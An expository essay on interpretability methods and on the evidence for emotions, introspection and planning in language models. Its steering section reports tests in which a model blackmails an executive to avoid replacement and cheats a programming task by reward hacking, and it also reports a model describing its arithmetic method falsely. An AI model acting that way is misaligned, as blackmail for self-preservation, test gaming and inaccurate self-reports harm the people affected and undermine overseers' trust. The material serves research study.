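Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what the network can no longer do. Later layers still need input in its place, so researchers have to choose a replacement. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which gives a shared mathematical framework for methods of this kind, lists four common choices: zeros, the component's average activation, its usual activation with random noise added, and its activation on a different input. The choice can matter because if a component's activation is always close to 50, for example, later layers never normally receive a zero, and the output may go wrong for that reason alone. Even when the replacement causes no such problem, ablation shows only whether the network uses the component, not how it uses it.

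Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with the sentences "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs a language model on the first sentence and saves one component's activation, then runs the model on the second sentence with the saved activation in place of the component's own. If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

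Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations:

new activations = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the direction and α sets the strength. Anthropic's researchers steered a model this way with their emotion directions. A large α can push activations far outside their normal range, so successful steering shows that a direction gives some control over behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses that direction. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that a steering direction may mix several concepts and that other directions may work just as well.

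### Testing a whole explanation

Causal abstraction is a way to test an explanation step by step. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing any step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks that it adds the first two and then adds the third, and that a group of activations called L holds the first partial sum. The test has three steps:

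1. Give the network 4, 5 and 6, and save the activations at L. If the researcher is right, they stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Give the network 1, 2 and 3, for which its normal answer is 6.
3. Replace the activations at L with the saved ones and let the network finish.

The researcher's explanation predicts 9 + 3 = 12. If L held only the first number, the answer would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If later layers ignored L, the answer would still be 6, even though a probe might read the partial sum from L perfectly.

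An answer of 12 is still not enough. Each number in the first set is three more than its counterpart in the second, so the answer would also be 12 if L held the sum of the last two numbers (1 + 11) or of the first and third (2 + 10). Saving the activations from 2, 7 and 9 instead would separate these possibilities, since they would then predict 12, 17 and 13. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and calculate

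interchange-intervention accuracy = swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts / all swaps tried

According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the algorithm abstracts the network exactly if the accuracy is 100%, and approximately if it is lower. A network can do its task perfectly and still score low on this measure, because it may reach the right answers by a different algorithm.

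Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to networks trained on difficult logic problems. A BERT model solved 88% of the problems, and swaps showed that it partly followed the steps of the logical rules behind them. An older type of network solved only 46% and showed no such structure.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger ran the addition test on a real language model. They trained GPT-2 Small until it could add three numbers between 1 and 10 perfectly, then tested several hypotheses at each of its 12 layers. Because a network may spread a quantity over many activations, they used distributed alignment search, which is described in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). This method learns a rotation that gathers the quantity into a few new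 coordinates. Researchers swap those coordinates, then rotate the activations back.

Up to layer 4, the three numbers were separate, and by layer 11 only the total was left. Between those layers, no partial sum fitted perfectly. The sum of the first two fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it has no access to the third number when it reaches the second. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that these layers represent different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combined several simple algorithms, applying each only to the inputs it explained well. This made the explanation more accurate, but at the strictest settings it covered fewer inputs.

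The hypothesis that a layer held the total scored 100% at every layer, including early ones where the network had not yet added anything. This happened because swapping in all the information about another set of three numbers produces that set's total, whether or not the network has already added them. A perfect score can therefore establish very little if the hypothesis is weak.

### Two routes to the same answer

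Suppose a network has two components, A and B, that each detect harmful requests, and the network refuses a request if either is active. In the table, 1 means active and 0 means inactive.

| Experiment | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1 | 1 | Refuses |
| Harmful request, ablate A | 0 | 1 | Refuses |
| Harmful request, ablate B | 1 | 0 | Refuses |
| Harmful request, ablate both | 0 | 0 | Complies |
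| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | Complies |
| Harmless request, patch A from a harmful one | 1 | 0 | Refuses |

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever either of two components, A or B, is active. Each component is then sufficient for refusal but not necessary. A researcher who ablates one component at a time will see the refusals continue and conclude that neither matters. Another who only patches A into harmless requests may call A the refusal mechanism and never discover B. If the model instead refused only when both components were active, ablating either one would stop the refusals, and patching in either one alone would have no effect.

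Joshi and colleagues therefore support testing both whether a component can produce the behaviour and whether the behaviour survives without it. But even this might not reveal B. Researchers would have to ablate components in combination to find it, and a network with only 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

Real networks can be even harder to interpret, because a backup may start working only after an ablation. McGrath and others found this in language models in 2023, and researchers call it the hydra effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats redundancy as the main reason causal methods can produce conflicting explanations of the same behaviour.

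### A patch that wakes a dormant path

A patch can also produce exactly the predicted answer by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that copies its input, x, to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

The first unit changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries information from the input to the output.

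An input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3) and an input of 7 gives (7, 0, 7). Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The runs differ by 4 in the first unit and by nothing in the second. Patching along the combined direction adds half of that difference to each, giving (5, 2, 3). The output is then

0 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7

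The researcher would expect this answer if the chosen direction carried the input. But the third unit, which actually carries it, still holds 3. The patch has switched on a normally silent unit by using variation in another unit that has no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one in which John gives an apple to Mary. Earlier researchers who worked out how the model tracks which name comes first had found no significant role for one component of layer 8. When Makelov and colleagues patched in that whole component's activity from a sentence with the names in the other order, the model's preference for the right name strengthened slightly. But when they searched the component for the single direction with the largest effect and patched only that, the preference fell by 47%.

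They then removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output. This should have made little difference if the rest was the real mechanism, but the reduction in the model's preference for the correct name fell to 14%. A direction in the main stream of activations, which runs from layer to layer, passed the same check. It reduced the preference by 141%, so that on average the model favoured the wrong name, and still reduced it by 128% after the removal.

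Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the real examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this for the tiny network, where rotating the axes used to describe the hidden units can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. They also consider whether the layer 8 component contains two real signals that normally cancel out, but find this unlikely because their results suggest that very many layers would need such a pair.

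Some of this disagreement is about purpose. A direction that works through a dormant path may be adequate for someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but not for someone who wants to know how the model normally gets its answer. Dormant paths may also explain why researchers can sometimes edit a fact by changing weights in a layer that doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by opening a dormant path.

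### Does the explanation work on other prompts?

Most intervention results are averages over a particular set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues collect cases in which the results did not hold on other prompts. In one, ablating a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts, but the circuit was unreliable on different ones. In another, edited facts reverted to their old values when someone reworded the question. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the circuit researchers find can also change with minor details of the experiment.

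*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests whether a component's activation still plays its supposed role when researchers move it to another prompt. If an attention head signals addition to the rest of a model, moving its activation to a subtraction prompt should push the model towards adding. Quirke studied heads in versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion weights, using simple tasks such as arithmetic, comparing numbers and working out dates.

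One of the most promising cases was a group of five heads that Qwen needs to add and subtract clock times. Ablating them made the right answer about 6.5 times less likely, but made right answers to other kinds of question at most 1.6 times less likely. Probes could decode information about the task from the heads. Restoring the leading head's own activation while the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of the damage. Many researchers would take these results as good evidence that the leading head selects the operation.

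Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt to a matching subtraction prompt, which made the answer to the addition prompt about 3.4 times as likely. When the activation instead came from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target, the source prompt's answer became about 3.8 times as likely. The patch was therefore carrying over something general about the source prompt, not addition in particular. Quirke reports eight heads or groups of heads that passed the earlier tests, and none of them transferred the operation cleanly.

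A head may be necessary for addition because it maintains some information about the prompt that the model needs, without holding the instruction to add. Similarly, taking the battery out of a radio stops the music and putting it back restores the music, but moving the battery to another radio doesn't bring the station with it.

The experiment is strong evidence that the first three tests don't establish a portable role, but much weaker evidence that no such role exists. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the operation might be stored in other components or spread over many heads. The test might also have missed a transferable operation. As a check, Quirke took a direction known to carry a task and added it to Qwen's activations. This raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt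 explicitly asked for the opposite task, which is the harder condition in which Quirke tested the heads.

### Can experiments single out one explanation?

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out all its rivals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations of networks are identifiable by training networks so small that they could check a huge number of candidate explanations. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, a function that is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to calculate it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

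Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits within it that could each compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' steps with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

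The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of one circuit.

XOR is unusually easy to explain in many different ways because it has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models learn far more than four functions, so they could have fewer competing explanations than these small networks. But size alone is unlikely to help. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

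Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about how researchers match activations to the steps of an algorithm. Distributed alignment search normally allows only a rotation, which is a linear change. If researchers allow any reversible change, however complicated, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, provided that

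- someone could in principle list all the possible inputs,
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer,
- some activation in each layer would lead to each possible output, and
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.

Roughly speaking, if every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough mapping can work like a lookup table. For any swap, it can supply activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The algorithm then passes the test because of the mapping, even if the model doesn't implement that algorithm.

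The theorem proves only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find one in Pythia language models, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. With a flexible mapping, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear mapping, this accuracy rose in a model with 410 million weights roughly as the model learned the task.

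### What narrows the field?

The results of Sutter and colleagues suggest allowing only simple mappings. This would rule out many false matches, but it might also rule out true ones, because networks don't always store information linearly. Linear probes for black and white discs, for example, would have missed the board in the Othello network. Sutter and colleagues suspect linear mappings are right for the names task, but admit they can't formally justify this.

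Another remedy is to test the mapping on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on some names and tested it on others, it performed poorly on the new names. A mapping that had found a real mechanism for tracking names should have worked on them too. Testing the mapping on random networks also helps, since a mapping that succeeds there is too flexible.

Richer interventions help with redundancy. Ablating A and B together reveals effects that ablating them separately misses, and swapping in activations from 2, 7 and 9 distinguishes partial sums that activations from 4, 5 and 6 cannot. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends limiting the permitted explanations when too many fit the data, and using more targeted interventions when several routes in a network could each produce the behaviour.

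Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation, or the one with the fewest parts, still left more than one candidate in their experiments. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of a completely different one just because it needs one more neuron.

Researchers may not need to settle on a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Researchers can also be confident of whatever is common to all the explanations that pass the tests. In the lobster simulations, hundreds of thousands of circuits remained possible, but one particular synapse had to be weak in all of them. Similarly, if every explanation that passes the tests includes a step that detects repeated names, that step is well supported even if nobody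 knows exactly where it happens.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues match claims to evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of three levels, which are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not by itself establish a claim at the next.

Suppose researchers want to know why a language model refuses some requests. If its activations in one layer predict which requests it will refuse, then refusal can be read from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because earlier layers might affect both the activations and the answer. If the researchers change the activations and the model refuses more often, they have shown that the change causes refusals under the conditions they tested. Other mechanisms may also cause refusals, and the change may not work against new jailbreaks.

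A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in a particular case. For example, after a model complies with a harmful request, researchers may want to know whether a certain change to its activations would have made it refuse. A positive answer applies only to that request, and extending it to others requires a more general account of how the model works.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Typical examples were saying that a model "encodes" a concept or calling a set of components "the circuit" on the basis of patching alone. The figure depends a good deal on how strictly one reads such words, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem to immature terminology rather than unreliable findings.

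They also regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for some claims. A doctor can't undo a treatment and give the same patient a different drug, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and see what that change does. It is much harder to find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, because researchers need to know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm and what else to hold fixed.

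## How well supported are claims of emotion, introspection and planning in language models?

Researchers at Anthropic have used interventions to support three well-known claims about Claude models: that Claude has functional emotions, that it can sometimes notice what is happening in its activations, and that it picks a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments exactly, and most follow-up studies use other models.

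### Getting emotions out of stories

Sofroniew and colleagues built their 171 emotion directions from stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it 100 premises, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour who wants to put up a fence, and asked for 12 stories on each about a character feeling a given emotion. The model had to convey the emotion through cues such as actions, dialogue and bodily sensations, without naming it or using a direct synonym. This makes the "afraid" direction less likely to be just a detector for the word "afraid".

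The team ignored the first 49 words or word fragments of each story, because the emotion might not yet be apparent. Some of the resulting directions still responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the team recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions along which these varied most, and removed them from the emotion directions. The main findings also held without this step.

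Similar emotions had similar directions, and the directions differed most between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. A direction's position on this scale had a correlation of 0.81 with people's pleasantness ratings of 45 emotions in an earlier study. This is not strong evidence of anything like human emotion because, as Sofroniew and colleagues point out, a much simpler system that turns words into lists of numbers might show the same arrangement.

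A better test used two messages that described a wedding anniversary party in the same words. One user said the marriage had been going well lately, and the other said it had been hard. In the model's later layers, the "happy" direction was less active when the marriage had been hard, even on the identical sentences, so it was not just detecting cheerful words.

### What steering changed

To measure Claude's preferences, the team asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, then converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" direction tended to score lower (−0.74).

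The researchers then steered the model by adding an emotion direction to its activations while it read half of the activities. "Blissful" raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. With a 212-point lead, an activity would be chosen over an otherwise equal one about 77% of the time. Across the 35 emotions tested, those that had been associated with higher scores before steering also tended to raise scores when added (a correlation of 0.85). Merely confusing the model would not produce this pattern. But the steering was strong, with each added direction half as large as the model's typical activations.

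The effects on misbehaviour needed only a tenth of that strength. In one test, the model plays an email assistant called Alex, which learns that a new AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, the model must write a program that sums a list of numbers faster than any legitimate solution can. It can cheat, which researchers call reward hacking, by using a shortcut that passes the tests but gives wrong answers on other lists.

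| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly towards it.

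The other emotions serve as controls. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so an unpleasant emotion is not enough to cause it. Steering slightly towards anger increased blackmail, but steering strongly towards it reduced blackmail, because the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Making the model less nervous also increased blackmail, and its reasoning then showed fewer moral doubts. Together, these results are hard to explain as the effect of a general disturbance to the model.

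The steering changed the model's activations but didn't always show in its text. When the team suppressed "calm", the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters, but when they added "desperate", it sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed.

The blackmail test used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the finished model recognised such tests so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. Sofroniew and colleagues say that emotion directions are one of many causes of these behaviours.

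### A concept of an emotion or a state like one?

The results above could occur because Claude has a concept of desperation, as any novelist does, because it is in a state that works like desperation, or for both reasons.

The evidence that the directions represent concepts of emotion is very good, because they track other characters' emotions as well as the assistant's. When the team looked for directions specific to the assistant, they instead found one set for whoever is speaking and another for the other person in the conversation. These worked much the same way when the speakers were called "Person 1" and "Person 2". The directions also seem to predate the training that made the model an assistant. The model's emotional responses before and after that training had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally charged ones.

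An emotion should also belong to someone and last for a while, but Claude's emotion directions mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a more lasting state by training a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed their emotions, hid them or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

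Sofroniew and colleagues don't think this rules out a functional emotion. A language model can look back at earlier text whenever it produces a word, so it could work out the assistant's emotional state each time instead of storing it. They also reject the objection that the model is only playing a character. They compare the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. Claude does its work by playing the assistant, so if the assistant's desperation leads it to cheat on a programming task, the user gets a program that doesn't work.

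That is a good reason to take the directions seriously, but it doesn't show that they represent only emotions. Desperate characters in stories probably often act rashly, so the "desperate" direction may partly represent a character about to do something rash. If so, steering with it would cause blackmail more directly than the word "desperate" suggests. Researchers could test this by deriving the direction from stories in which desperate people behave scrupulously and checking whether it still increases blackmail.

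Other groups have found emotion directions in other language models and used them to change the tone of the output. These results support the claim about concepts but are less relevant to whether emotions drive a model's decisions.

### Can a model notice a thought that someone planted?

Asking Claude whether it is in an emotional state is not a reliable way to find out. Language models learn from so much human writing about inner life that they can describe feelings convincingly without using information about their own activations. Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers on the emotion study, told Scientific American that when Claude describes its conscious experience, it is probably "making stuff up".

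Lindsey devised a test of such reports in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He told Claude that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he had added the direction for a particular word to Claude's activations. He found these directions in much the same way as the emotion directions, but with prompts such as "Tell me about trumpets". Claude succeeded if it reported an injected thought and identified it correctly before writing anything that would give the answer away.

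Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which suggests an actual false-alarm rate below about 3%. If a model detects 20% of injections and never gives a false alarm, a "yes" is excellent evidence of an injection. But a "no" is weak evidence against one, lowering the probability only from 50% to 44% when half the trials contain an injection. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiment was "kind of on hard mode", because Claude had never encountered anything like it in training.

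Lindsey ran several controls:

- Injecting the same directions did not make Claude more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".
- Random directions worked less well. Even at a much greater strength, Claude noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials.
- Claude might have claimed to detect a thought just to get a chance to talk about the injected word. Lindsey therefore told it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of injections.

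The result depended on the wording. When Lindsey asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested introspection.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally said it was an accident. But if he had also injected the direction for "bread" into Claude's activations before the word appeared, Claude was more likely to say it had meant to, and it made up a reason. Injecting the direction after the word did not have this effect. So Claude seems to check what it said against its earlier activations, even though the reason it gives is false.

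Lindsey concludes that Claude has some "functional" introspective awareness, which is unreliable and depends on the context. His definition requires the model's report of its internal state to be accurate and to depend on that state without relying on the model's own output. It also requires the model to represent that it is in that state, which he says the experiments do not show directly. He suggests that the model may simply have a mechanism that detects when its activations are unusual for the context.

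### Simpler explanations

Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) says Lindsey's result "looked a lot like introspection". Other researchers have since searched for simpler explanations.

One possibility is that injections make a model say "yes" to everything. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting the Disturbance* with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Once they adjusted for its usual preference for "no", the model appeared to detect injected thoughts with up to 97% accuracy. But the same injections pushed it just as far towards "yes" when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so the model had shown no ability to detect injections.

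Hahami and colleagues then injected a direction into one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence had the injected thought, a question it could not get right just by answering "yes". The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the injections were in later layers. An injection in an early layer is similar to changing the words the model reads, so the model may have been picking out an odd sentence much as it would pick out one with a misprint.

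Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two much larger models with 821 different concepts. At the best layers, Qwen3 235B reported an injected thought in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither gave a false alarm, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

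Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. On their account, correct names come from the injection itself, which makes the model more likely to mention the injected word whether or not it has detected anything. Two further experiments support this. When they put the right word into the model's side of the conversation beforehand, the model named the concept correctly much more often, but its detection rate rose less. When they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it named the right concept far less often.

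Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen control questions. With one of the most effective injections, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of its coherent answers agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At the best layers, it reported injections into itself more often than it gave any of these other answers, so they think some of its detection is real.

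The models may be detecting that something is odd rather than that their internal activity has changed. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that "my activations were altered" and "something is odd" are true on exactly the same trials in Lindsey's experiment. They added trials in which they altered nothing inside the model but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported injected thoughts on these trials too. Even when the models could choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, they could not reliably tell injections from manipulated prompts.

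This is good evidence that the models weren't detecting injections as such. They might still be able to introspect, since a person can notice a thought without knowing where it came from. Singh and colleagues accept this, and also that they could not test the Claude models Lindsey used. They argue that even a perfect detection rate would not be enough to show introspection. A simple alarm that goes off whenever a model's activations get too large would also detect injections, without representing anything about the model's thoughts.

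Some evidence points the other way. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) describes a Qwen model with 32 billion weights that denied that anything had been injected, although its middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection that faded before the output. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts had been injected. This suggests that the model detects more than the presence of something unusual, though Lederman and Mahowald would ask how much of that information comes from the injection making the right word more likely.

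Tests without injections have given mixed results too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another study, models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in certain ways. But a model could predict its own answer by starting to work it out, which would give it an advantage over outsiders without monitoring its thoughts.

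In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated injection experiments on a wide range of models and described the results as "fairly messy". He thinks other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, and that researchers with access to the most promising models now have to show that those models are different.

### How attribution graphs work

In March 2025, Lindsey and others at Anthropic published a set of studies that aimed to trace the steps by which an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produced particular answers. Individual neurons are hard to use for this because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so the team trained a replacement model in which about 30 million features replace the original's neurons. As in a sparse autoencoder, only a few features are active at once, and many are easy to interpret.

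For a given prompt, the researchers fix the replacement's attention, which determines where in the text it looks, to match the original's. They also add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The input to each feature is then a simple sum:

input to feature t = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ + corrections

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations of earlier features and w₁ to wₙ are the strengths of their connections to t. Each product is one earlier feature's contribution to t. An attribution graph is a diagram of the largest contributions, from the words of the prompt to the output. For example, when the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas, which contributed to the answer "Austin".

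The corrections guarantee that the replacement gives the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right. Without them, the team's best replacement for a smaller test model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. Because attention is held fixed, a graph also can't explain why the model attended to particular parts of the prompt. The researchers therefore treat graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the original model. They say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

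### Choosing the rhyme first

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written the first word of the new line. This suggests that the model planned for the rhyme rather than writing most of the line without a plan and finding a rhyme only at the end.

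When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green" there instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", though this broke the rhyme. In a test on 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word about 70% of the time.

The introspection studies found that steering often makes a model mention the injected word, so the final word alone is weak evidence of planning. The rest of the line is better evidence, because the model wrote several words that made "green" a sensible ending instead of writing "green" at the first opportunity. However, the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

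Later work on other models suggests that this kind of planning is far from universal. Jatin Nainani and others gave a similar rhyming task to Google's much smaller Gemma 2 2B and found that it improvised, selecting a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen studied Qwen models of several sizes. They counted a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both caused it to produce that word and shaped the words before it. In simple cases, such as choosing "an" because "accountant" would come next, planning increased with model size. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom used it to plan far ahead.

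### An explanation that doesn't match the calculation

The team also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph showed that the model did two calculations in parallel instead of carrying the 1 as children learn to do at school. One gave a rough total of about 92, and the other gave the last digit, which must be 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

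When the team asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1. According to Scientific American, this textbook explanation did not match Claude's inner workings. Claude had presumably learned to add from many sums and to explain addition from many explanations, and nothing in its training required the two to agree. Lindsey points out that people may not know how they do mental arithmetic either.

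This case is awkward for anyone who hopes to check an interpretation of a model by asking the model. The model's answer was correct and its explanation was fluent, but the explanation described the wrong method. A researcher who relied on that explanation would have looked for a carried digit that this model didn't use.

### How strong a claim does the evidence reach?

The evidence establishes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has concepts of emotions and that these affect its behaviour. It partly supports the stronger claim that the model has states that play the role of emotions, since pressure activates the "desperate" concept, which makes rash acts more likely. But nobody has found a lasting state that belongs to the assistant in particular, and the experiments don't address whether the model feels anything.

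The best-supported claim about introspection is that some models' reports about themselves depend on their activations and are occasionally accurate. In open models, sensitivity to something unusual explains most of the results. Lindsey's controls make it unlikely that Claude was answering "yes" indiscriminately, but they don't show that Claude monitors its thoughts in ordinary use, when nobody has injected anything.

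The planning claim is narrower and has better support. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes represents a rhyming word before it starts a line, and that representation helps determine the words leading up to the rhyme. The model is planning one line of verse ahead, which is not evidence that it makes long-term plans or has goals of its own. The arithmetic result is good evidence that a model can describe its own method incorrectly, but it comes from a simple kind of sum and doesn't show how often this happens.

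## Would a confirmed mechanism amount to understanding?

If researchers found a mechanism in a language model, showed that the model relies on it and ruled out every rival explanation, they would know how the model does something. Whether the model understands anything would still depend on what understanding is, and philosophers disagreed about that long before language models existed.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

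In 1980 the philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. He thought that simulating a mind likewise doesn't produce one. In his best-known argument, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules for matching symbols and passes out excellent answers. The person does everything a computer running the same program would do, but doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

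Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. They reply that the person is only one part of the system, as a neuron is one part of a brain, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and still understand nothing. Functionalists also argue that simulating some processes reproduces them. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated pocket calculator does add, because adding is getting from the right inputs to the right outputs by suitable steps. If understanding is like adding, a good enough simulation of understanding is understanding.

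No experiment on a network can show whether simulated understanding is real understanding, the way simulated addition is real addition, or only an imitation, like simulated rain. A patient person could carry out any network's calculations by hand, so Searle's objection applies to every mechanism that researchers might find. But a doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis is sensitive to what causes the disease can set the objection aside, because the answer would be the same whether or not Searle is right. Most of the debate about mechanisms concerns understanding in this functional sense.

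### A machine that looks everything up

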